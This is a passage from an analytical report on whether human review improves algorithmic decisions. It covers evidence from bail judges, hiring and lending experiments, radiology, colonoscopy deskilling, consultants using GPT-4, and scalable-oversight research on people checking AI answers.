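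Research on forecasting also suggests that the size of a change may help identify useful overrides, but the results conflict. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite Fildes and colleagues, who found that departures from a recommendation helped only if they were large, and Tan and Staats, who found that they helped only if they were small. Perhaps people make large changes to a forecast mainly when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, but a company would have to check this against its own records.

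### How bail judges compared with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. They were free to override it, but the law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit another offence, so their performance is easier to assess than that of a manager with several goals.

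The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A lender has the same problem with applicants it refuses. Researchers who looked only at the people judges released would leave out many of the cases where the judge and the algorithm disagreed.

Angelova and colleagues dealt with this in three steps. They first held the release rate fixed. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This comparison avoids penalizing a judge merely for being more lenient than the algorithm.

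Answering that question requires the average risk of everyone below a given score, including people whom judges detained. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges working at similar times saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released is close to the average for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if all defendants were released.

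They repeated the calculation for different risk scores and compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. After allowing for chance variation, they estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or about 300 more offences a year.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a random choice of whom to release. That estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The 90% figure is much more certain, with a standard error of 6 points, and it changed little under other assumptions. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, the share was still 87%.

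The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm, so their overrides must have contained real information. Experience, sex, political affiliation, legal training and the frequency of overrides didn't predict a judge's performance, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones mostly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant cases. After hearing about a defendant who had been charged with a serious violent crime while free before trial, they became less willing to release other people. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) found that the weaker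 judges' release rate fell by about 12 percentage points, while the better judges showed no such fall.

These comparisons are only suggestive. The researchers couldn't identify the best six judges with confidence, so their "high-skill" group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some of those judges probably did worse. Still, judges' past results partly predicted their later ones. Judges whose misconduct rate was one percentage point above the algorithm's in the first half of the period were on average 0.69 points above it in the second half.

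The judges in this court usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and that report included the algorithm's inputs. Loan reviewers who spend five minutes on the same file the system used are in a similar position. A lender that wants useful overrides would do better to look at each reviewer's record than to rely on seniority.

### When people and AI do better together

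Bail judges and retail managers might be unusual, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers many kinds of tasks. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

People with AI did much better than people alone. But on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The table shows this second comparison in standard deviations, and negative figures mean the combination did worse.

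| Results included | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Tasks in which people chose among set options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Tasks in which people created something, such as text or images | +0.19 (−0.09 to +0.48) |
| AI better alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| People better alone | +0.46 (+0.28 to +0.66) |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between it and the loss for decisions is statistically significant. Most decisions that companies automate, such as whether to grant a loan, are choices among set options. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how case review usually works.

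One experiment in the collection illustrates how relative skill matters. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. For every 100 reviews, people must have overruled four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. With pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone managed 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The recruiters who would have done better by following their AI fit the pattern seen with the hotel reviews.

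An October 2026 update found much the same with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the research and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

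That last figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. Its interval overlaps with the 2024 one, so the loss hasn't clearly grown. People checked only a small amount of the AI agents' work, though a second AI system checked 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

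Both analyses mix very different tasks and measures, so neither gives a number that a lender could apply to its own office. They do show that, to justify review, a company has to compare its staff working with AI against the AI alone, not only against staff working without AI. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better where each handled different parts of a task, but the researchers warn that something else about those experiments could explain the better results.

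### The overrides worth keeping

A defender of human review can accept these averages and still object to ending overrides, because an average can hide a minority of very good overrides, such as the buyers' decisions on new car parts and the better discounts at Zalando. If a company can identify that minority in advance, it should keep those overrides and block the rest.

Zalando's method of identifying bad overrides may misclassify some good ones. It compares the profit margins predicted for the human price and the algorithm's price. If those predictions rely on the same wrong estimate of demand as the algorithm, an override that corrects the error will look like a bad one. The experiments suggest that the method works for ordinary discounts, but they don't show that it would recognise a good override when the software is badly wrong, which is when overrides matter most.

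The objection is stronger when one prevented disaster could pay for years of small losses. Suppose the lender's reviewers make 680 overrides a month and lose an average of $50 on each, or about $408,000 a year. They would break even if one override in 100,000 prevented a $5 million loss, perhaps by exposing a fraud ring. Such a success would come about once in 12 years. Five years without one would prove little, because reviewers who were breaking even would have a two-in-three chance of the same record. To rule out the break-even rate with 95% confidence, the lender would need about 300,000 overrides without a success, which would take nearly 37 years.

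The bail study partly tests this argument. When Angelova and colleagues weighted offences by their cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm, and counting only violent offences gave similar results. But within each type of offence they used the lowest available cost, so a murder counted the same as an assault. This gave a cautious estimate of the average cost of the judges' mistakes, but left out much of the harm from the rarest and worst crimes.

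The disaster argument can also count against overrides, because a person can override a safe decision and cause a large loss. At the lender, a reviewer who reverses a refusal may let in the fraud ring. And where no single decision can do much harm, as with an extra carton of shampoo, the argument doesn't justify overrides that lose money on average.

For ordinary losses, a company can learn from its own records whether overrides help, if it keeps the machine's original decision, the override, the reviewer's reason and the eventual result. A lender already learns what happens when reviewers turn a refusal into an approval, because it makes those loans. When they turn an approval into a refusal, it could make a random tenth of the loans anyway, up to a modest amount, and see how many borrowers repay. It could then compare profits by reviewer, type of applicant and stated reason. With enough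 categories, some will look profitable by luck, so it should look for profitable kinds of override in one half of the data and check them in the other.

The lender needs other evidence for rare disasters. It could replay past frauds and software failures with reviewers who don't know the outcome, or plant severe errors among real files. Such tests can show whether reviewers recognise a known kind of disaster and, if the lender also counts false alarms, how often they object to sound decisions. The lender would still have to estimate how often disasters occur.

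## Errors that reviewer and machine share

Even an attentive reviewer who is willing to object may catch few of the machine's errors, because the files that mislead the machine often mislead the reviewer too. Review helps only to the extent that the reviewer and the machine err on different cases.

Suppose the invented lender's system gets 500 of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, or 5%. A reviewer who decided the same files without seeing the system's answers would get 20% wrong. If the reviewer is equally likely to err whether or not the system did, their errors are independent, and both are wrong on 20% of those 500 files. That is 100 files, or 1% of the total. But if the reviewer errs on 80% of the system's mistakes, perhaps because the same forged payslips mislead both, they are both wrong on 400 files, or 4%.

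| Of 10,000 files | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 100 | 400 |
| Only the system wrong | 400 | 100 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Both right | 7,600 | 7,900 |

The reviewer makes 2,000 errors in each column, so the lender couldn't work out which column applies to it from the reviewer's overall accuracy. The lender would have to look separately at the cases the system got wrong.

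Independence isn't enough to make the final decisions better. If this reviewer always had the last word, the lender would end up with 2,000 wrong decisions whether the reviewer's errors were independent of the system's or shared with it, four times as many as the system makes alone. An independent but weaker reviewer is more useful for flagging decisions for someone else to check. If every disagreement went to a senior underwriter who always found the right answer, 100 wrong decisions would remain if the errors were independent and 400 if they were shared. The underwriter would open about six files for each system error found in the first case and 17 in the second.

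Some shared errors occur because the reviewer sees the machine's answer, and these should disappear if the reviewer decides before seeing it. Errors that occur because the reviewer and the machine rely on the same evidence or have the same biases would remain.

### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

EU law expects human overseers to correct an AI that discriminates. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people do this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

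The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much of a 300-point return to share with someone who had lent them 100 points. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had paid back more.

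About a third of the professionals worked without AI, a third with a "fair" AI and a third with a "generic" one. Both AIs graded applicants by age, education, income and an interview score. The generic AI also used gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

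Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and rated the two about equally fair. The researchers had expected people to follow the fair AI more. Neither AI had much influence on any single choice. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were far apart, professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

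The generic AI's bias still affected the results. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender preference disappeared. With the generic AI, male professionals went from favouring women to favouring men, while the change among female professionals was smaller. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians, and this effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without AI. German professionals still preferred Germans when using the fair AI, even though it ignored nationality.

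A rate of 55% can have this effect because small influences add up when they favor the same group. Suppose an AI compares one man and one woman for each job and recommends the man 80% of the time. If reviewers with no preference of their own follow the AI 55% of the time, they will choose the man for 53% of jobs. Over 10,000 jobs, men would get 600 more than women, even though reviewers rejected 45% of the recommendations.

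The researchers also tested whether a fair AI might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager will hire a man unless the woman is at least two points better, and she is one point better. An accurate AI shows the manager the true gap, so the man gets the job. Without the AI, the manager might overestimate the gap and hire the woman. The experiment did not support this worry, because people's stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

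The professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose did, but those applicants did no better than a random selection would have, and having an AI didn't help. Bankers with the generic AI chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, while the borrowers it recommended repaid 120. For the fair AI, the figures were 107 and 115. The researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the AIs, so these figures may overstate the AIs' accuracy. The figures also suggest that leaving out gender and nationality made the AI less accurate, so a reviewer who thinks only about repayment has a reason to accept the generic AI's discrimination.

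A reviewer may recognise an AI's bias and let it through because the company seems to want the same thing. Some professionals seemed to reason this way. The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who mostly saw their role as representing their employer and weren't inclined to challenge its guidelines. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination by AI.

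In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call the pattern algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The term describes how the professionals rarely followed the advice and ignored most of what was useful in it, but not how they still picked up some of the generic AI's bias towards men and Germans.

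The experiment was a paid online task that differed from real hiring and lending in several important ways. Nobody's career or home depended on the result. The "job" was five minutes of adding up, so a recruiter's experience was of little use in judging applicants. The professionals saw six facts about each applicant and couldn't ask for more, and the "interview score" came from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. In workshops, participants objected that income isn't relevant to hiring and that the AI's grades came without enough explanation. Professionals may have followed the AI less than they would follow a system they knew, or discriminated more than they would with a real applicant and a personnel department watching. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much of an AI's bias would affect decisions in a real bank, though it is good evidence that a warning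 and a human decision-maker don't reliably remove that bias.

### Advice that creates a bias

The European professionals had their own preferences, so it is hard to separate the prejudice they shared with the machine from the influence of its advice. An American experiment separates the two better, because its participants treated people of different races about equally until they saw biased advice.

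In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 online participants to screen résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants saw five male candidates in each round. Two were white and two shared another race (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was of a third race and lacked the qualifications. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified one had to pick two from one race and one from the other.

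The first round came without advice. In the other three, participants saw recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves, which, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), let them match the moderate bias to rates they had measured in real AI models. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and nobody else. The results for the eight better-paid jobs were:

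| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly, whichever race it favoured. For the lower-paid jobs, they favoured white candidates in 85% of cases when the advice recommended only white candidates, and in 14% when it recommended none. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington that people accepted the AI's biases unless these were obvious. The last two rows of the table are less reassuring, because people mostly followed advice that recommended only one race, even though that bias is fairly obvious.

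Doubting the advice protected people only partly from its bias. Severe bias against white candidates still made people who called the recommendations poor about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates for better-paid jobs. People who said the advice hadn't been important to them changed their choices by 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. These comparisons were exploratory, so the exact figures may not hold up, but they are another reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how much a machine influences them.

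Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often. Companies use similar tests in bias training, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence for buying such training.

The experiment's main weakness as a test of oversight is that the four real candidates were equally good, so no individual choice was a mistake. The results show how easily advice sways people choosing between similar candidates, but they don't show that people would follow it in rejecting a clearly better one. Real shortlists contain many near-ties, though, so the effect could still matter a great deal to applicants.

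The Americans may also have followed the advice so much more than the European professionals did because they were choosing between equal candidates. The professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and age, and they had opinions about all three. They were also specialists, while most of the Americans had little or no experience of hiring. The Americans picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, so some of them were probably hardly reading the résumés. The analysis excluded those rounds.

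### What a reviewer can add

The European researchers deliberately gave the professionals no facts that the generic AI lacked. Reviewers with information of their own, like the car-parts buyers who talked to manufacturers, are less likely to be wrong on the same cases as the machine.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such information with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities from past patients' chest X-rays, either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimates, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but used only the image.

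Many abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each estimate with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one X-ray with an abnormality and one without, the AI gave the first a higher probability 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's estimate and a radiologist's would have done so 88% of the time, so the radiologists' estimates contained some useful information that the AI's lacked.

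Seeing the clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion, a gain of a little under one percentage point on an average gap of about 22. Part of that gain may come from the method, because the specialists had also seen the history and radiologists who saw it were likely to agree with them more.

Seeing the AI's estimates did not significantly improve the radiologists' own estimates on average, although the AI performed better than most of them. The radiologists did take the AI into account, moving their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, and only 16% of them thought it inaccurate. Their estimates improved when the AI predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain.

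### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to a combination of two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treat it as independent evidence even though both are based on the same X-ray.

The researchers estimated how radiologists combine the two. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times as common its score is among patients with the abnormality as among patients without it. The rule that best matched the radiologists' behaviour was

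log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence

Someone who combined the two correctly would give both a weight of 1, but count only the new part of the AI's evidence.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI gives a score that is 16 times as common among patients who have the abnormality as among those who don't. If the AI's score reflects entirely new evidence, the odds should rise from 1 to 4 to 16 to 4, or a probability of 80%. If it reflects only the shadow that the radiologist already took into account, the estimate should stay at 20%. A radiologist using the estimated weights would say about 38% in both cases, which is far too low in the first and far too high in the second.

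Treating the AI's score as independent can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have the abnormality, and a radiologist who sees a clear shadow puts the chance at 70%. The AI gives 30%. That is twice the average, so a radiologist who treats the score as independent becomes more confident. But the AI would normally give a clear shadow a much higher score, so 30% should lower the radiologist's estimate.

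The researchers estimated that radiologists who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those, seeing the AI's output moved estimates about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' opinion. In another 25%, radiologists would move in the right direction without overstating the AI's evidence, and estimates came 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52%, they would move in the right direction but overstate the evidence, and estimates ended up about 3 points further away. The gains and losses almost cancel out, so the average shows no benefit.

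This explanation is more specific than saying that radiologists trust the AI too much or too little. Telling them to rely more on the AI would help when its output adds new information and do harm when it repeats what they already know. The researchers conclude that, unless people learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

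The participants had seen only 50 example cases with this AI before they began, and people who worked with one system for years might learn when it repeats their reading. The AI's design also dates from 2019. Software can use clinical histories, but this AI lacked them because privacy rules and practical difficulties made them hard to collect for training. A hospital that gives its AI the notes and test results would get more accurate estimates, but its radiologists would have less to add.

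A loan reviewer who phones an employer about a payslip has evidence that the system lacks, until the lender adds the employer's answers to the system's inputs.

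## The skill a reviewer needs, and how it is lost

A reviewer also has to know how to interpret the evidence. An experienced loan officer may recognise that an applicant's income is seasonal, or that a payslip doesn't look like the ones the employer usually issues. Consultants who want people to handle only the exceptions assume that staff will still have this skill when an exception reaches them. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to doubt this.

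### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with designers, who automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. The remaining work is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Operators then lose their skill because they no longer practise it. Their movements become clumsier, and they recall less of what they know about the plant, since recall depends on use. Classroom teaching can't replace this practice for new operators, because people build such knowledge mainly by acting and seeing what happens. Because operators take over when something has gone wrong, they face harder cases than average with less practice than they used to have.

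How far the first step applies depends on how many decisions the machine leaves to reviewers. If the invented lender's system escalates 15% of its 10,000 monthly applications, reviewers decide 1,500, but if it escalates 0.5%, they decide only 50. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Escalated files are also unusual, so a reviewer who sees only those may forget what a normal file looks like.

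The second step is partly about speed. Operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its current state, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this. A loan reviewer can usually spend an extra hour on a difficult file, and Bainbridge thought people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Someone trying to stop an AI agent that is deleting records is closer to the operator who has to take over suddenly. The paper also has no measurements of how fast skill fades.

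The third step depends on the assumption that easy cases prepare people for hard ones. They probably do when the hard case is a variation on a familiar one, such as a well-made forgery of a common payslip. They are less likely to help when an applicant has income from three countries, because a reviewer learns little about foreign tax documents from thousands of ordinary files.

Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a machine because it judges better than people, even reviewers who stay in practice can't use their own judgement to decide which of its answers to reject. She concluded that they could only assess at a more general level whether its decisions were acceptable, which is close to what proponents of strategic oversight recommend today. This limit is a serious problem for predictions of default, but it matters less for factual errors such as a misread income, which even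 a poor forecaster can spot.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who averaged nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

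The two groups of patients may have differed, however. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could explain some of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for specialists, Zhou (2025) also points out that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

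Detection was only 25.3% even with the AI on. If nothing else had changed, an AI that normally improves detection should have raised it above the original 28.4%. Perhaps the doctors' own performance had dropped so much that the AI made up for only half of the loss, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A few doctors also account for much of the result. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the drop among the men could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

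Three months would be a very short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a loss of effort rather than ability, and might be easier to reverse.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the figures below are comparable only within each row.

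| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on other days in the same months | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But their interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%, so they can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, perhaps because they didn't rely on it much.

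Even a temporary loss of skill would matter to a company, because a reviewer who usually sees the system's recommendation sometimes has to decide without it, as the Polish doctors did. So far, the evidence that working with recommendations makes people worse at deciding without them is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

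### Training the next reviewers

Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand and were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Companies that automate junior work could face the same problem. Today's experienced loan officers, for example, learned by deciding routine applications.

Suppose a trainee at the lender needs to decide 3,000 ordinary applications, with someone correcting mistakes, to become a good reviewer. When five people decided all 10,000 applications a month, each could reach that number in about six weeks. If the system escalates only 1% of applications, a trainee who decided every escalated one would need two and a half years, and the senior staff would get no practice in the meantime.

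The lender can, however, give trainees thousands of old applications whose outcomes it already knows, so they learn each result at once instead of waiting a year for a default. Bainbridge recommended simulators for similar reasons, while noting that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The larger obstacle may be that companies have little incentive to pay for this practice. It costs money now, produces no decisions and brings benefits years later, and each company can hope to hire people a competitor has trained.

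The available evidence on this argument is only indirect. In the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues expected the less experienced doctors to learn something lasting from the AI. These doctors' detection rate was higher after the AI phase than before it, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The first and last phases were also an average of 17 months apart, long enough for the doctors to have improved anyway, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial therefore can't show whether the AI helped or held back their learning.

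Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Doctors who had trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the difference in performance.

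In both countries, trainees still did every examination themselves while the AI pointed things out. The worry about junior staff is that the machine will do the whole job, leaving them nothing to practise on. The colonoscopy results don't give a company grounds to dismiss that worry, but it shouldn't treat the effect as established either.

### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer sometimes takes less skill than producing it, and then losing the skill to do the task matters less. Suppose software reports that a $10,000 loan with 36 monthly payments of $332 carries interest of 1% a month. A reviewer would need trial and error to find that rate by hand, but could check it with one calculation, which shows that the payments are worth almost exactly $10,000 at that rate.

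Similarly, a lawyer may need hours to find a court decision that supports an argument, but anyone with access to a legal database can check within a minute whether a cited decision exists. Judging whether the decision supports the argument takes longer and requires some legal knowledge.

A market analysis is much harder to check. Suppose an AI recommends that the lender expand into loans for dental clinics. A reviewer can check every figure in the report against its source, find them all correct, and still miss that the report leaves out a planned change in how insurers pay dentists. To be confident that nothing important is missing, the reviewer has to redo much of the analysis.

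### Consultants and a case the AI got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports an experiment that used a problem of this kind. It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About half of them worked on a task that the researchers and BCG had chosen to be beyond the ability of the AI, the April 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

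These 373 consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet that looked complete. The notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had both documents. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to use it.

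| Help received | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and instruction | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Taken together, the two AI groups were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without AI. The AI group that received instruction seems to have done worst, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

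Most consultants could solve the problem without GPT-4, and the groups were similar at the start, so lack of skill can't explain the result. Some of those with GPT-4 must have had the ability to find the right answer but not used it. A company that protects its reviewers' skills can therefore still get poor reviews if reviewers see the machine's answer first.

The last column of the table gives scores for how well the recommendations were argued, from graders who didn't know the right answer. Recommendations written with AI scored higher even when they were wrong. A senior manager who judged the work by its clarity would have preferred the group that was wrong most often.

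The experiment used one problem, chosen because GPT-4 failed at it, so it doesn't measure how often AI makes people perform worse. On 18 other tasks, which GPT-4 could do well, the remaining consultants worked about 25% faster with AI and produced better answers. A current model might solve the brand problem, but its errors would then occur on harder problems, where a reviewer may be even less likely to notice what the AI missed.

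### Research that makes people more confident in wrong answers

Reviewers who don't know enough to judge an answer can look things up. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. The paper is about scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to check AI systems that know more than they do.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's group thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But in the transcripts for one of the two tasks, a test of factual knowledge, Recchia's group found that people sent the model more messages on questions they got wrong (an average of 5.6) than on questions they got right (4.5), and that they did best when they sent none.

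Recchia's group suggests a simpler explanation. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. Suppose someone taking a multiple-choice test with four options per question knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest. They would score 47.5% on average. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person accepts the model's answers to the 70% they don't know, they score 30 + 0.6 × 70, or 72%. That is higher than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't caught any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

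This advantage shrinks as models improve. If the model gets 95% right, the same strategy scores 96.5%, so the person adds 1.5 points instead of 12. If the model also has all the information the person has, the person adds nothing.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They may have sent more messages about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. On the second task, the stories were too long for anyone to read in full in the time allowed, and the number of messages made no significant difference. The strategy would have been useless there because nobody knew the answers beforehand. Reviewers' own knowledge therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the earlier success.

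The researchers then ran two experiments using questions that few participants could answer unaided, on surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 online participants each discussed four questions with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who simply talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. People who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The published paper names the model as GPT-3.5, but an extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), names it as GPT-4. Both models date from 2023.

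In the second experiment, the researchers paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no gain in accuracy.

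The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Some increase in confidence is reasonable after a search that finds no problem. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a layperson's search would expose a fifth of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to about 79%. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to about 63%, because the search exposes some of them, whereas in the experiment it rose.

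People's research helped a little, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise a contradiction. GPT-4's suggestions didn't help much either. For the questions it had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

A loan reviewer knows more about loans than these freelancers knew about surgery, so the result applies best to a company that replaces experienced reviewers with untrained ones. Such a company might expect the new reviewers to look up whatever they don't know, but this experiment gives it little reason to rely on that.

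### Directing an agent without formal training

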